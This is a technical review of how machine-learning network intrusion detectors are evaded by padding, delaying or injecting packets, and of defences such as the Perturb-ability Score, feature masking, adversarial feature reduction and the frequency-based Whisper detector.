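# Defending machine-learning network intrusion detectors against evasive traffic

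## What a learned intrusion detector sees and what an attacker can change

A network intrusion detector watches the traffic on a computer network and raises alerts when it finds signs of an attack. Older detectors compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns analysts recorded from earlier attacks. According to *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024), signatures produce few false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody has catalogued and go out of date quickly. Many newer detectors therefore use machine learning. Developers train a model on past traffic, and the model scores new traffic by measurements such as packet sizes, packet counts and timing.

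An attacker can influence some of those measurements by changing the size or timing of packets, which can sometimes make a model misjudge malicious traffic as harmless while the attack still works. Researchers call this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example. Evasion requires only the ability to send packets, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker needs some way to write to the model's training data to corrupt it.

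### From packets to an alert

In an invented example, a program on an infected machine is guessing passwords for a login service, opening a new connection for each guess. A sensor on the network copies every packet and records its arrival time. Encryption now hides the contents of most packets, so many detectors analyse flows instead. A flow is one record summarising the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection.

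*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains how metering software builds these records. The software reads five properties from each packet's header: the two addresses, the two port numbers and the transport protocol. It then searches a table of open records for one with the same five values. If it finds one, it updates that record's counts and times, and otherwise it opens a new record. It closes a record when one side ends the connection, or when no packet has arrived for a set period. This idle timeout is typically 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks. A separate limit, often between 5 and 30 minutes, splits connections that never go idle into several records.

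Most records measure the two directions of traffic separately. Client-side features measure the packets sent by the party that opened the connection, and server-side features measure the replies. Datasets usually label them "forward" and "backward". According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), CICFlowMeter, a widely used extraction tool, defines the forward direction by who sends the first packet of a record.

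The model receives the finished record as a list of numbers and returns a score. Suppose the password guess scores 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator has set the alert threshold at 0.80. The detector raises an alert, and an analyst decides what to do about it. Operators generally choose the threshold by how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) set it at the score that only 1% of harmless validation flows exceeded. The false alarm rate can drift after the threshold is set. On traffic from later in the same recordings, between 1.4% and 1.6% of harmless flows exceeded the threshold.

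### What padding and delay do to the record

The table below shows eight features of one password guess, before and after two simple changes. For padding, the program adds 1,000 bytes of filler across the packets that carry data, and the server discards the filler. For delay, the program lengthens its longest pause by two seconds.

| Feature | Original | With padding | With delay | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
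| Client packets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Client bytes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Longest gap between client packets | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Server packets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Server bytes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Bytes per second, both directions | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Mean packet size, both directions | 200 | 250 | 200 | 250 |

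Padding directly changes only the client's bytes, but it raises three numbers, including the byte rate. Delay lengthens the longest gap and the duration and lowers the byte rate, so an attacker can use one change to offset the other's effect on the rate. Padding plus a half-second delay would leave the rate at exactly 2,000 bytes per second, because 5,000 bytes would take 2.5 seconds. The mean packet size, the duration and the longest gap would still reveal the change.

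These links are arithmetic. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give formulas for calculating eight such features, including the packet rates, the byte rate and the average sizes, from packet counts, byte totals and duration. The links often hinder the attacker, because changing one feature can change others unintentionally. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) call the features that shift unintentionally "collateral damage". For example, a longer gap between packets may lower the model's score, but it also increases the flow's duration, which may raise the score again.

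The server-side rows do not change in this example because the server sends the same replies. Many studies use this observation to set rules about what the attacker may change. Zaro allowed changes to 42 of 82 features and kept the server's packets, the TCP control flags and the initial window sizes fixed. Zhang and colleagues instead let the attacker set the server's packet and byte counts directly, arguing that attackers can inject traffic and fragment or pad packets. Evasion rates measured under such different rules are hard to compare.

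The program's timing can also affect what is recorded about the server. If the program paused for 40 seconds on a network with a 30-second idle timeout, the metering software would close the record and start another when traffic resumed. Each record would then hold only some of the server's ten packets, even though the server had behaved as before.

### Feature lists that no traffic can produce

Much of the research on evasion changes the list of numbers directly instead of changing the packets. We therefore distinguish feature space, the lists of numbers that the model reads, from traffic space, the real packets from which software computes those lists. Many papers call traffic space "problem space".

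Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize the distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Let *z* be a piece of traffic, φ the extraction step, and φ(*z*) = *x* the resulting feature list. An attack in feature space looks for a change δ that makes the model classify *x* + δ as harmless. A real attacker can only apply some transformation *T* to the traffic, and the model then receives φ(*T*(*z*)). Extraction generally has no inverse. Many packet sequences may produce *x* + δ, or none may, and the closest achievable traffic may carry unwanted changes in other features. They call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

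For the password guess, an optimiser can easily propose feature values that no packets could produce. Gradient methods calculate how the score responds to each feature and change the features accordingly. Such a method might propose 1,500 client bytes, an unchanged duration of 2 seconds and a rate of 1,200 bytes per second. But the server sends 3,000 bytes, so the total is 4,500 bytes and the rate must be 2,250 bytes per second.

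Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how often altered features contradict one another. They started from 4,788 denial-of-service records that a neural network had detected, altered the features with two gradient methods, and checked the results against eight relationships that must hold within any flow. One of these is that the mean packet length lies between the minimum and the maximum. At the largest change they allowed, the stronger method, applied only to volume features, produced 3,895 successful evasions, of which 3,894 failed at least one check. The simpler method, applied only to timing features, produced 2,942 evasions, of which only 58 failed. This is weak evidence that the timing changes were realistic, since seven of the eight checks concern byte counts and packet lengths. When the researchers altered packets and extracted the features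 again, no record failed a check.

A detector may be vulnerable even if the attacks tested against it produced inconsistent flows. Zaro also found that most altered flows, between 74% and 93% depending on the attack, broke identities that hold for all genuine flows. When Zaro recomputed the dependent features after every step of the attack, evasion remained about as easy. Under one strong attack, a small neural network detected 18.7% of altered flows without this repair and 20.7% with it. The attack therefore did not depend on the contradictions in this case, although even a repaired list of features may not correspond to any real packets.

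### What makes a change realizable

A realizable perturbation is a change to real traffic that keeps the traffic valid, leaves the attack working, and is within the attacker's resources.

Valid traffic doesn't always make a working attack, as an example in *SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) shows. Slowloris is a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open for as long as possible. Suppose the attacker leaves 20 to 30 seconds between packets, and the server drops any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. If the shortest and longest gaps are changed to 22 and 28 seconds, the attack still works. With gaps of 18 and 32 seconds, the traffic is valid, but the server closes the connection and the attack fails. A shortest gap of 26 seconds with a longest gap of 24 is impossible. If a model misjudged all three as harmless, a careless experimenter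 would count all three as successful evasions.

How much a change hinders the attacker is more a matter of degree. If the password program makes one connection at a time and each guess takes 2 seconds, it can make 1,800 guesses an hour, and the two-second delay cuts that to 900. The attacker could recover the lost speed by opening connections in parallel, but that might set off a different alarm. Studies in feature space usually don't measure how much a change hinders the attacker and limit the size of the change instead. In Zaro's experiments, the largest change considered realistic could multiply a typical feature by about 1.9, while a stress test allowed a factor of about 5.

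Pierazzi and colleagues list further requirements that may matter in practice. The altered object should look plausible to a human inspector and survive any filtering before the model. Yet researchers have often neglected to check even whether the attack still works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) observes that existing traffic-space attacks had not been evaluated for this.

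### What the attacker knows and can observe

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute exactly how the score responds to each feature. A black-box attacker does not know the internals and can at most observe the detector's verdicts. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as some of the features or the type of model. Some papers also apply "black-box" to attackers who can read the model's numerical score. Access to the score is a considerable advantage, because the attacker can tell that a change helped slightly even when the verdict stays the same.

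In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) break these labels down into five powers: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to change either the traffic or the feature list. They consider full knowledge of the model unlikely, since an intruder who could read it would already control well-protected machines. Feedback is also scarce, because alerts go to an administrator's console. An attacker might still infer the detector's verdicts if it automatically blocks traffic, or might buy the same commercial product and test it in private. The most realistic attacker, in their view, changes real traffic, guesses some of the features from general expertise and receives no feedback.

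An attacker without access to the detector can train a substitute model, craft traffic that evades it, and hope that the same traffic evades the real detector. This is known as transfer. In Zaro's stress test, one small neural network still detected 75.8% of attack flows when the examples were built on a substitute. Detection fell to 22.0% when the same optimisation method used knowledge of the network's internals, and to 18.7% under an attack that could query the network's scores. A defence that looks adequate against transferred examples may therefore not have been tested hard, which is why later tests also use adaptive attacks, designed against the specific defence.

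### How studies count success

The detection rate is the share of attack samples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it wrongly flags. On traffic that nobody has altered to fool the model, these figures describe its clean performance. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real attacks, and the F1 score combines precision with the detection rate:

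F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of attacks detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed.

F1 depends on the mix of traffic in the test set. A detector that catches 80 of 100 attack flows and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises one false alarm when the test set has 100 harmless flows, giving an F1 of 0.88. With 10,000 harmless flows, the same detector raises 100 false alarms and its F1 falls to 0.57. Measures that average over every possible threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), can also mislead. In one of Zaro's tests, a model had an AUROC of 0.949 out of 1 for port scans, a kind of attack absent from its training data, but detected only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

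Attack success rate is the share of altered attack samples that escape detection, but papers disagree about which samples to include. Suppose that the same detector, which already misses 20 of the 100 attack flows, faces altered versions of all of them. Thirty of the 80 flows it used to catch now escape, and the 20 it used to miss still do. Three calculations are possible:

- Counting every escape gives 50 out of 100, or 50%.
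- Counting only new escapes, among flows that the detector originally caught, gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.
- Counting only new escapes, but dividing by all attempts, gives 30 out of 100, or 30%.

The 50% figure counts the model's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attacker. By that method, an "attack" that altered nothing would have a 20% success rate. Espindola and colleagues divide new escapes by the number of samples originally caught, while elShehaby and Matrawy's formula uses all attempts as the denominator. The choice hardly matters for a strong detector, but it can make a large difference for a weak one, or for one that a defence has made weaker on ordinary attacks. The neural network that Espindola and colleagues tested had missed only 149 of 4,937 records before any were altered, so including them would have raised the highest success rate from 81.4% to about 82%.

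### The main public datasets

Most of the evidence on defences comes from a handful of public datasets:

- **NSL-KDD** is a revision of the KDD'99 benchmark, and its publisher, the University of New Brunswick (UNB), concedes that it may not represent real networks perfectly.
- **UNSW-NB15**, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), contains nine types of attack from a commercial traffic generator, described by 49 features including the label.
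- **CIC-IDS2017** covers five days of traffic with about 80 CICFlowMeter features, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that users found enough errors in it for researchers to issue corrected versions.
- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** is a larger successor with similar features, and it too has a corrected version.
- **The Kitsune captures** are packet recordings of attacks on small networks of cameras and other connected devices, released with an anomaly detector of the same name.

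### Where a defence can act

Defenders can counter evasion at several stages. When choosing features, they can drop or mask measurements that attackers can easily change with padding and delay. During training, they can include altered attacks with the correct label so that the model learns to recognise them. They can run several models that use different features, so that an attacker must fool more than one at once, or add a separate test to flag inputs that appear manipulated. For some models, they can also prove that no change within a stated limit will alter the classification. They can limit what attackers learn from the detector, for instance by hiding scores or making its reactions harder to interpret. Lowering the alert threshold is a cruder remedy that catches more altered attacks but gives analysts more false alarms.

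## Choosing features that are costly for the attacker to change

An attacker cannot evade a detector by changing a measurement that the detector does not use. Suppose a detector scores the password guess using only the number of packets and the number of bytes that the server sends back. Padding and delay change neither number, so the altered guess gets the same score as the original. Even full knowledge of the model would not help the attacker. If a transformation *T* leaves every feature that the model uses unchanged, the model receives the same input for *T*(*z*) as for *z* and must return the same output.

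The remaining features still have to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic. Two server-side counts may be hard to change but still useless, because a server rejects a wrong password in much the same way whether it came from an attacker or a forgetful employee.

### What the attacker controls

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts flow features into three groups. Directly controllable features include the packets, bytes and flags that the source sends, and the flow's duration. Indirectly controllable features are aggregate statistics that an attacker can influence by repeating behaviour across many flows. Uncontrollable features depend on the remote host or the network infrastructure.

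A password-guessing program directly sets how many bytes it sends. It indirectly affects a UNSW-NB15 feature that counts how many of the last 100 connections came from the same source and used the same service. Each new guess raises that count, and slower guessing would lower it. The program does not set the length of the server's rejection message, although an attacker may be able to provoke different replies.

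An attacker may also be able to change a feature but gain nothing from doing so. The program could write any destination address into its packets, but the guesses would then reach the wrong machine. elShehaby and Matrawy call a feature "non-perturb-able" if changing it would break the connection or the attack, even when the change is easy.

Researchers disagree about which features an attacker can change. Zaro held the TCP flags constant because the protocol software, rather than the attacker, controls how the exchange is framed. But *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can request a connection that already exists, which adds a packet carrying the connection-request flag without disrupting the attack.

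### The Perturb-ability Score

elShehaby and Matrawy turn such judgements into a number between 0 and 1, the Perturb-ability Score, where a higher number means that an attacker can change the feature more easily. It has five components:

1. **Function** is 0 if the feature identifies the protocol, an address or port that the attack needs, or a property such as the service or connection state. Otherwise it is 1.
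2. **Range** is 1 if the feature can take more than 255 values and 0 if it can take only one. For a number of values *V* between 2 and 255, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (*V* − 2)/253, so a yes-or-no feature gets 0.5.
3. **Correlation** is 0.5 + 0.5/2^*c*, where *c* is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
4. **Access** is 1 for features of the client's own traffic. A server-side feature, or one that spans several flows, gets 1 if it correlates highly with one client-side feature, 0.5 if it correlates with several, and 0 if it correlates with none.
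5. **Spread** is 0.5 for means, standard deviations and other features that depend on packets throughout the flow. Otherwise it is 1.

The score is the geometric mean of the five:

PS = (function × range × correlation × access × spread)^(1/5)

A single zero makes the whole score zero, while a component of 0.5 only lowers it.

The range component's upper limit comes from images, where a pixel's colour channel takes values from 0 to 255. An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the changes too small to notice. Network attackers don't have this restriction and may need large changes, so a feature with few possible values limits how much they can change it.

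The correlation component reflects how hard it is to move linked features in different directions, such as lengthening a flow while shortening the gaps between its packets. elShehaby and Matrawy reason that each additional correlated feature halves the chance that all the desired directions agree. They keep the component at 0.5 or above because some attackers alter traffic blindly, without following an optimiser, and because an expert might get around the correlations.

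The correlations come from the dataset, so the same feature can score differently on different networks. This is a weakness, particularly in the access component. A server-side feature may correlate with a client-side one because the recorded programs all behaved alike, even though the attacker might be unable to change one through the other. The correlations can also miss a link that an attacker could exploit if the recordings contain no examples of it.

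Features that score 0 are classed as low, those that score at least 0.87 as high, and the rest as medium. The 0.87 cutoff is about the fifth root of one half, so a feature stays in the high class if one component is 0.5 and the others are 1. elShehaby and Matrawy encourage practitioners to adjust these thresholds.

The table below works through three cases. With three correlated features, the correlation component is 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625.

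| Feature | Function | Range | Correlation | Access | Spread | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest client-side gap, three correlated features | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | High |
| Mean client-side packet size, three correlated features | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | Medium |
| Server-side feature, uncorrelated with client-side ones | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 or 1 | 0 | Low |

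The longest gap would remain in the high class however many features correlated with it, because the correlation component cannot fall below 0.5. The spread component lowers mean packet size to medium, but this feature isn't difficult to change. The client in the password example sends ten packets averaging 100 bytes, and padding one of them by 1,000 bytes would double the average. Defenders should therefore be cautious about treating medium features as safe.

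On UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 features were in the low class, 4 in the medium class and 18 in the high class. On a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of the 88 features were low, 19 medium and 31 high. elShehaby and Matrawy then reviewed eight published papers on traffic-space attacks and listed the features that each attack would probably alter. Most were in the high class, and fewer were in the medium class. Client-side gaps, packet lengths and payload sizes appeared so often that elShehaby and Matrawy call them "the usual suspects". The comparison relies on their own reading of the papers, so it supports the classification but doesn't measure how much each feature changes.

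### Dropping features or masking them

One of three ways defenders can apply the score is feature selection, in which they remove the easily changed features and train a new model on the rest.

During both training and use, developers can mask unwanted features, those whose score is at least the cutoff τ, by replacing each with a fixed value ν, such as its average in the training data. A masked feature carries no information, so the model cannot learn to rely on it. The model's input stays the same size, so developers don't need to rebuild the software around the model.

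Masking features only at inference, when the model is classifying new traffic, takes the least effort. Operators take a model trained on all the features and overwrite the unwanted ones as traffic arrives. They can change the mask immediately, without retraining. However, the model may have learned to depend on the features that the mask hides.

elShehaby and Matrawy compared these options with four models: a small neural network, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a random forest of 100 decision trees, and a convolutional network. Besides the two feature datasets, they used packet recordings of malware and harmless traffic from the Malware Capture Facility Project (MCFP). The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four models when only low-class features remained visible.

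| Version | UNSW-NB15 | Corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | MCFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.954–0.961 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.985–1.000 |
| Feature selection | 0.954–0.959 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.989–1.000 |
| Masking in training and use | 0.954–0.959 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.984–1.000 |
| Masking only at inference | 0.941–0.953 | 0.975–0.990 | 0.442–0.980 |

Feature selection and masking during training barely reduced detection performance. When features were masked only at inference, the random forest's false alarms on UNSW-NB15 rose from about 8 to about 13 per 100 detected attacks. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the same type of model went from missing practically no attacks to missing nearly 5%.

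The discarded features may still be useful on real networks. A score above 0.999 with all features indicates an easy dataset, on which many of the features may be redundant. elShehaby and Matrawy concede that dropping features could lose useful information, but suggest that researchers may have been using more features than they need.

To replace the lost information in the two feature datasets, elShehaby and Matrawy derived the region from the destination address and the application from the destination port. In a test network with a few victim machines, these features could be dataset shortcuts, which separate attacks from harmless traffic only because of how the dataset was made. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that regions are less prone to this problem than raw addresses. They left IP addresses out of the MCFP experiment, and feature selection preserved performance there too.

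### How the masked models fared under attack

For the MCFP test, elShehaby and Matrawy used an existing attack that adds small amounts of random padding to packets. The attacker knows nothing about the model and cannot query it. Against the unprotected SVM, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of TCP samples and 39.4% of UDP samples. Against the convolutional network, it succeeded on 38.4% of UDP samples but no TCP samples. It never succeeded against the small neural network or the random forest. All three versions of the defence reduced every success rate to 0%.

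The zeros follow almost directly from the design, because padding cannot affect a model that no longer uses the features padding changes. The experiment confirms that the score identified the features this attack changes, but it provides no evidence about an attacker who targets the remaining features.

A detector can also be very poor even when the attack success rate is 0%. With masking only at inference, the SVM's F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.44, and it caught only 30.6% of malicious flows before any were altered. The missed flows don't count as successful attacks because elShehaby and Matrawy count only flows that were caught before alteration and missed after it. They partly repaired the model by reweighting the two classes, recalibrating its probabilities and choosing a better threshold, which raised its F1 on malicious traffic to 0.82.

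A harder test used two attacks by Alhussien and colleagues that alter feature lists while keeping some features fixed, values within valid ranges and relationships between features intact. One attack estimates gradients by querying a model made of 100 decision trees, and the other uses full knowledge of a neural network. On 4,533 altered UNSW-NB15 samples, the query-based attack succeeded 19.8% of the time and the full-knowledge attack 59.7%. Masking at inference reduced both success rates to 0%, even when it covered only the high-class features, and both models kept F1 scores above 0.99. The inputs were not entirely realistic, since a quarter of the samples altered by the full-knowledge attack had failed to resemble valid traffic.

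elShehaby and Matrawy's threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector reads. An attacker who does know could concentrate on whatever remains. Earlier work by Sheatsley and colleagues found that changing just five randomly chosen features in feature space could succeed half the time. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that their method aims to leave robust features, not merely few features, and that attackers will probably find fewer than five they can change. This seems more plausible if defenders drop the medium class as well. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, keeping it would leave 19 features that their own score rates as changeable.

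### Using a simulated attack to choose the features

The Perturb-ability Score relies mainly on rules about network traffic. Han and colleagues instead attack their own detector and measure which features the attack exploits, a method they call adversarial feature reduction.

The attack has two stages. First, a generative network learns to produce feature lists that resemble harmless traffic but stay close to the original attack traffic. A search algorithm then changes the timing of real packets and injects extra ones, trying to bring the extracted features as close as possible to those targets. The attacker is limited in both the number of extra packets and the added time. In the looser setting, the attacker could add one packet for every two original packets and take five times as long.

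The defender runs this attack and calculates how far each feature moved towards its target:

*r* = 1 − (distance from target after the attack) / (distance from target before the attack)

An *r* of 1 means the feature reached its target, and 0 means it got no closer. If the altered sample evaded detection, the method subtracts *r* from the feature's robustness score; otherwise, it adds 1 − *r*. It then divides the total by the number of samples.

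For example, suppose the defender tests ten altered samples and six evade detection. The gap between packets moves 80% of the way to its target in the six successes and 30% in the four failures. The gap's score is (−6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.7)/10 = −0.2. Another feature moves 10% of the way in all ten samples, so its score is (−6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9)/10 = 0.3. The defender would remove the gap first.

Han and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of Kitsune's features and tested six kinds of attack. Without the defence, an attacker who knew the features and had the larger budget hid between 56% and 99% of the malicious packets that Kitsune originally detected. Removing the features cut evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed F1 by no more than 5%. In these tests, the method worked better than adversarial training or ordinary feature selection that also kept 80% of the features.

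Cutting evasion from 99% by just over half is a considerable improvement, but nearly half of those packets would still get through. The remaining features may also be easy to change in ways that the simulated attack didn't try. The scores were calculated for one attack against one detector, so a defender might need to recalculate them if either changes.

Kitsune's design helps explain why removing a few features can matter so much. It divides its features into groups and analyses each group with a separate small network. Han and colleagues found that more than half of these groups contained at least one of the 10% of features their attack exploited most.

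They also tried replacing Kitsune's packet-based features with flow features from CICFlowMeter. Against botnet traffic, evasion of Kitsune's model fell from 99.4% to 38.9%, and its F1 on unaltered traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.92. But the same change raised evasion of an SVM from 40.3% to 84.6%. The choice of features can affect robustness, but whether a given set helps or hurts may depend on the model.

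Keeping the chosen features secret did not stop the attack. An attacker who had to guess Kitsune's features from general expertise still hid between 33% and 83% of the packets.

### Do smaller feature sets help by themselves?

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues also removed features according to how an attack used them. They trained a model to distinguish distributed denial-of-service traffic from harmless traffic in CIC-IDS2017, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes many features at once in directions that mislead the model. They removed the feature that had changed most, retrained the model and repeated the process.

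The original model was 100% accurate on normal traffic and 58.6% accurate under attack. Removing features raised its accuracy under attack to 78.6% without reducing its accuracy on normal traffic. Against the smallest changes tested, cutting the model to about 50 features was enough to cancel the attack's effect. When the changes were twice as large, the model had to be cut to about 20 features, and when they were three times as large, even 20 features did not fully cancel the effect.

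Some of this gain may come from having fewer features. When an attacker can change every feature by a limited amount, removing a feature reduces the total change the attacker can make. But the choice of features also seems to matter. When McCarthy and colleagues built feature sets by adding features in the order the dataset lists them, accuracy under attack rarely exceeded 60%.

The experiment by McCarthy and colleagues provides no direct evidence about real traffic, because FGSM altered the feature lists without checking whether packets could produce them. FGSM could even change features such as the destination port. The researchers acknowledge that a successful real attack would need tighter constraints.

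In *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared two small feature sets. One contained 24 features describing timing and transmission rates. For the other, they ranked features by relevance with five statistical methods and kept those with at least 1% relevance under all five. This left 26 features for each version of CIC-IDS2017 and 22 for each version of HIKARI21, a newer dataset of probing and password-guessing attacks over encrypted traffic.

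They trained four models built from decision trees. The attack altered malicious samples for up to 15 rounds, using patterns intended to keep the features consistent. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the four models under ordinary training.

| Dataset | Timing features, normal | Timing features, attacked | Selected features, normal | Selected features, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
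| CIC-IDS2017 | 89–90% | Below 0.1% | 97–98% | 15–61% |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | Above 99% | At most 0.2% | Above 99% | 1–23% |
| HIKARI21 | 20–33% | About 0% | 20–33% | About 0% |
| Improved HIKARI21 | 84% | 0–26% | 85% | 10–68% |

A small feature set is not enough. The 24 timing features left plenty for attackers to change, and models that had performed almost perfectly on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 became practically useless against altered attacks. The selected set did better on three of the four datasets, and on the original CIC-IDS2017 it also cut the false-positive rate from almost 3% to about 1%. But most models using the selected set still missed most altered attacks, and adversarial training helped much more on those three datasets.

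The selection methods ranked features by relevance, regardless of whether an attacker could change them. On CIC-IDS2017, the three most relevant features were the longest idle time, the mean idle time and the flow's duration, all of which a client can change by waiting. The improvement may have come from adding other information, such as packet sizes, header sizes and connection flags, so that changing the timing alone was no longer enough to evade detection.

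Neither feature set could reliably detect even unaltered attacks in HIKARI21, which also suggests caution about results elsewhere that showed protection with almost no loss in performance. Vitorino and colleagues questioned the nearly perfect scores on the corrected CIC-IDS2017, because the corrections might have removed some of the variation in its attacks.

### Reading packet order as frequencies

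A defender can also keep measurements that the attacker controls but combine them in a way that makes common evasion tactics less effective. *Realtime Robust Malicious Traffic Detection via Frequency Domain Analysis* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes Whisper, a detector that does this by analysing the order of packets. Whisper mainly targets attackers who hide malicious packets among harmless ones.

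An attacker can change average packet size by adding harmless packets. If a program sends 100-byte attack packets and adds eight 1,000-byte harmless packets for each of them, the average rises from 100 to 900 bytes. The attack packets may still recur in a regular pattern, but a detector can no longer spot them from the average.

Whisper processes traffic in several steps:

1. It records each packet's length, protocol and time since the previous packet.
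2. It multiplies these values by fixed weights and adds them to get one number per packet. A solver chooses the weights beforehand so that the three properties interfere with one another as little as possible.
3. It divides the sequence of numbers into frames of 50 packets.
4. It applies a discrete Fourier transform to each frame, which measures how strongly the numbers rise and fall at different rates.
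5. It compresses the results with a logarithm and averages them over a window of frames.
6. It compares the average with ten typical patterns that it learned from harmless traffic, and flags the traffic if even the nearest pattern is too far away.

For a frame of *W* packets with encoded values *f*₁ to *f*_*W*, the transform is:

*F*_*k* = Σ *f*_*n* · e^(−2πi(*n*−1)(*k*−1)/*W*), summed over *n* from 1 to *W*

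Whisper squares the size of each *F*_*k* and stores ln(|*F*_*k*|² + 1)/*C*, where *C* is a constant that adjusts the scale. It keeps only the first *W*/2 + 1 values, because the rest mirror them, so a frame of 50 packets becomes 26 numbers.

Suppose a frame has four packets with encoded values 1, 5, 1, 5. The first three Fourier coefficients have squared magnitudes of 144, 0 and 64. If the same packets arrive in the order 1, 1, 5, 5, the squared magnitudes are 144, 32 and 0. The mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the encoded values do not change, so a detector that reads only those statistics cannot distinguish the two sequences. Whisper can, because the values alternate quickly in the first sequence and slowly in the second, which changes the coefficients.

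Fu and colleagues tested how much this helps by building a comparison detector that applied Whisper's clustering method to 17 ordinary flow statistics. On one vulnerability scan with no attempt at evasion, Whisper's AUROC was 0.996 and the comparison detector's was 0.603. The comparison detector did slightly better on some other attacks, including one type of flood.

To test evasion, Fu and colleagues mixed seven kinds of malicious traffic with harmless encrypted web traffic or video, using one to eight harmless packets for each malicious packet. Whisper's AUROC loss averaged no more than 3.0% and reached 10.46% at most. Kitsune lost as much as 35.4%, and the comparison detector did no better than guessing on some altered scans. Whisper's performance also changed little when the attacker imitated the packet lengths or sending rate of harmless web traffic.

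The 3% limit describes the average loss Fu and colleagues observed, and they did not prove that it holds for future attacks. Their mathematical analysis compares how much information the transform and ordinary flow statistics preserve. They assume that successive packet measurements are independent, which leaves out the recurring patterns that Whisper is supposed to find.

Whisper can also raise too many false alarms to be practical. Against one slow attack that sends forged packets to probe other people's connections, it had an AUROC of 0.932 without evasion. But at the reported threshold, it detected only 69% of the malicious traffic and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless traffic.

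Whisper is fast enough for large networks, processing up to about 13 gigabits per second on a server where Kitsune reached about 0.11. But attackers can still control packet lengths and timing. Fu and colleagues' evasion tests imitated or added harmless traffic but did not optimise the changes against Whisper itself, which later attacks did.

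## How far protected features can still be moved

elShehaby and Matrawy give server-side features and counts across connections as examples of measurements that attackers cannot access. But in their review of eight attack papers, they listed several server-side features among those that might change. They sorted the papers into six groups. For UNSW-NB15, attacks in five of the six groups could change how many bytes the server sends, and attacks in four could also change how many packets it sends.

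How much an attacker can change traffic features depends largely on which machines the attacker controls. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, base their definition of "host-space" perturbations on this idea and argue that researchers should reassess the security of learned detectors. An attacker who guesses passwords on someone else's server controls only the client. Malware that reports to its operator's server gives the attacker control of both ends of the connection, and an attacker with many infected machines can divide the work among them.

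### Replies that depend on the request

A client can change a server's replies by changing its requests. Suppose the password program attacks a website's login form and requests the home page over the same connection after each guess. If the home page takes 40 packets and 50,000 bytes, the server's packet count rises from 10 to 50, its byte total from 3,000 to 53,000, and its mean packet size from 300 to 1,060 bytes.

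Some server-side features change even if the replies stay the same. In the earlier example, the two-second delay cuts the server's byte rate from 1,500 to 750 bytes per second, because the server sends the same 3,000 bytes over four seconds instead of two. If the client waits before making its next request, the gap between the server's replies grows too.

The Perturb-ability Score can miss these links because it uses Pearson's correlation coefficient to detect them, which measures how closely two features follow a straight line. A short request can fetch either a small error page or a large file, so request size may barely correlate with reply size, even though the client chooses what to fetch.

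Injected packets might also draw extra replies from the server. Han and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing packets that the server should ignore, such as TCP packets with a sequence number it has already acknowledged. However, under the TCP standard, a host should answer most such packets with a short acknowledgement, which would raise the server's packet count.

*Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2019) describes a way to disguise a victim's reply without changing it. The Kitsune detector scores each packet using running statistics about earlier ones, so sending another packet first can change the reply's score. When Kitsune flagged a packet from the victim, the attack tried sending a decoy just before it and kept the decoy if both packets then scored below the alert threshold. The attack also delayed the attacker's own packets by up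 to 15 seconds or split them into smaller ones. The attacker needs a private copy of the detector to test each change.

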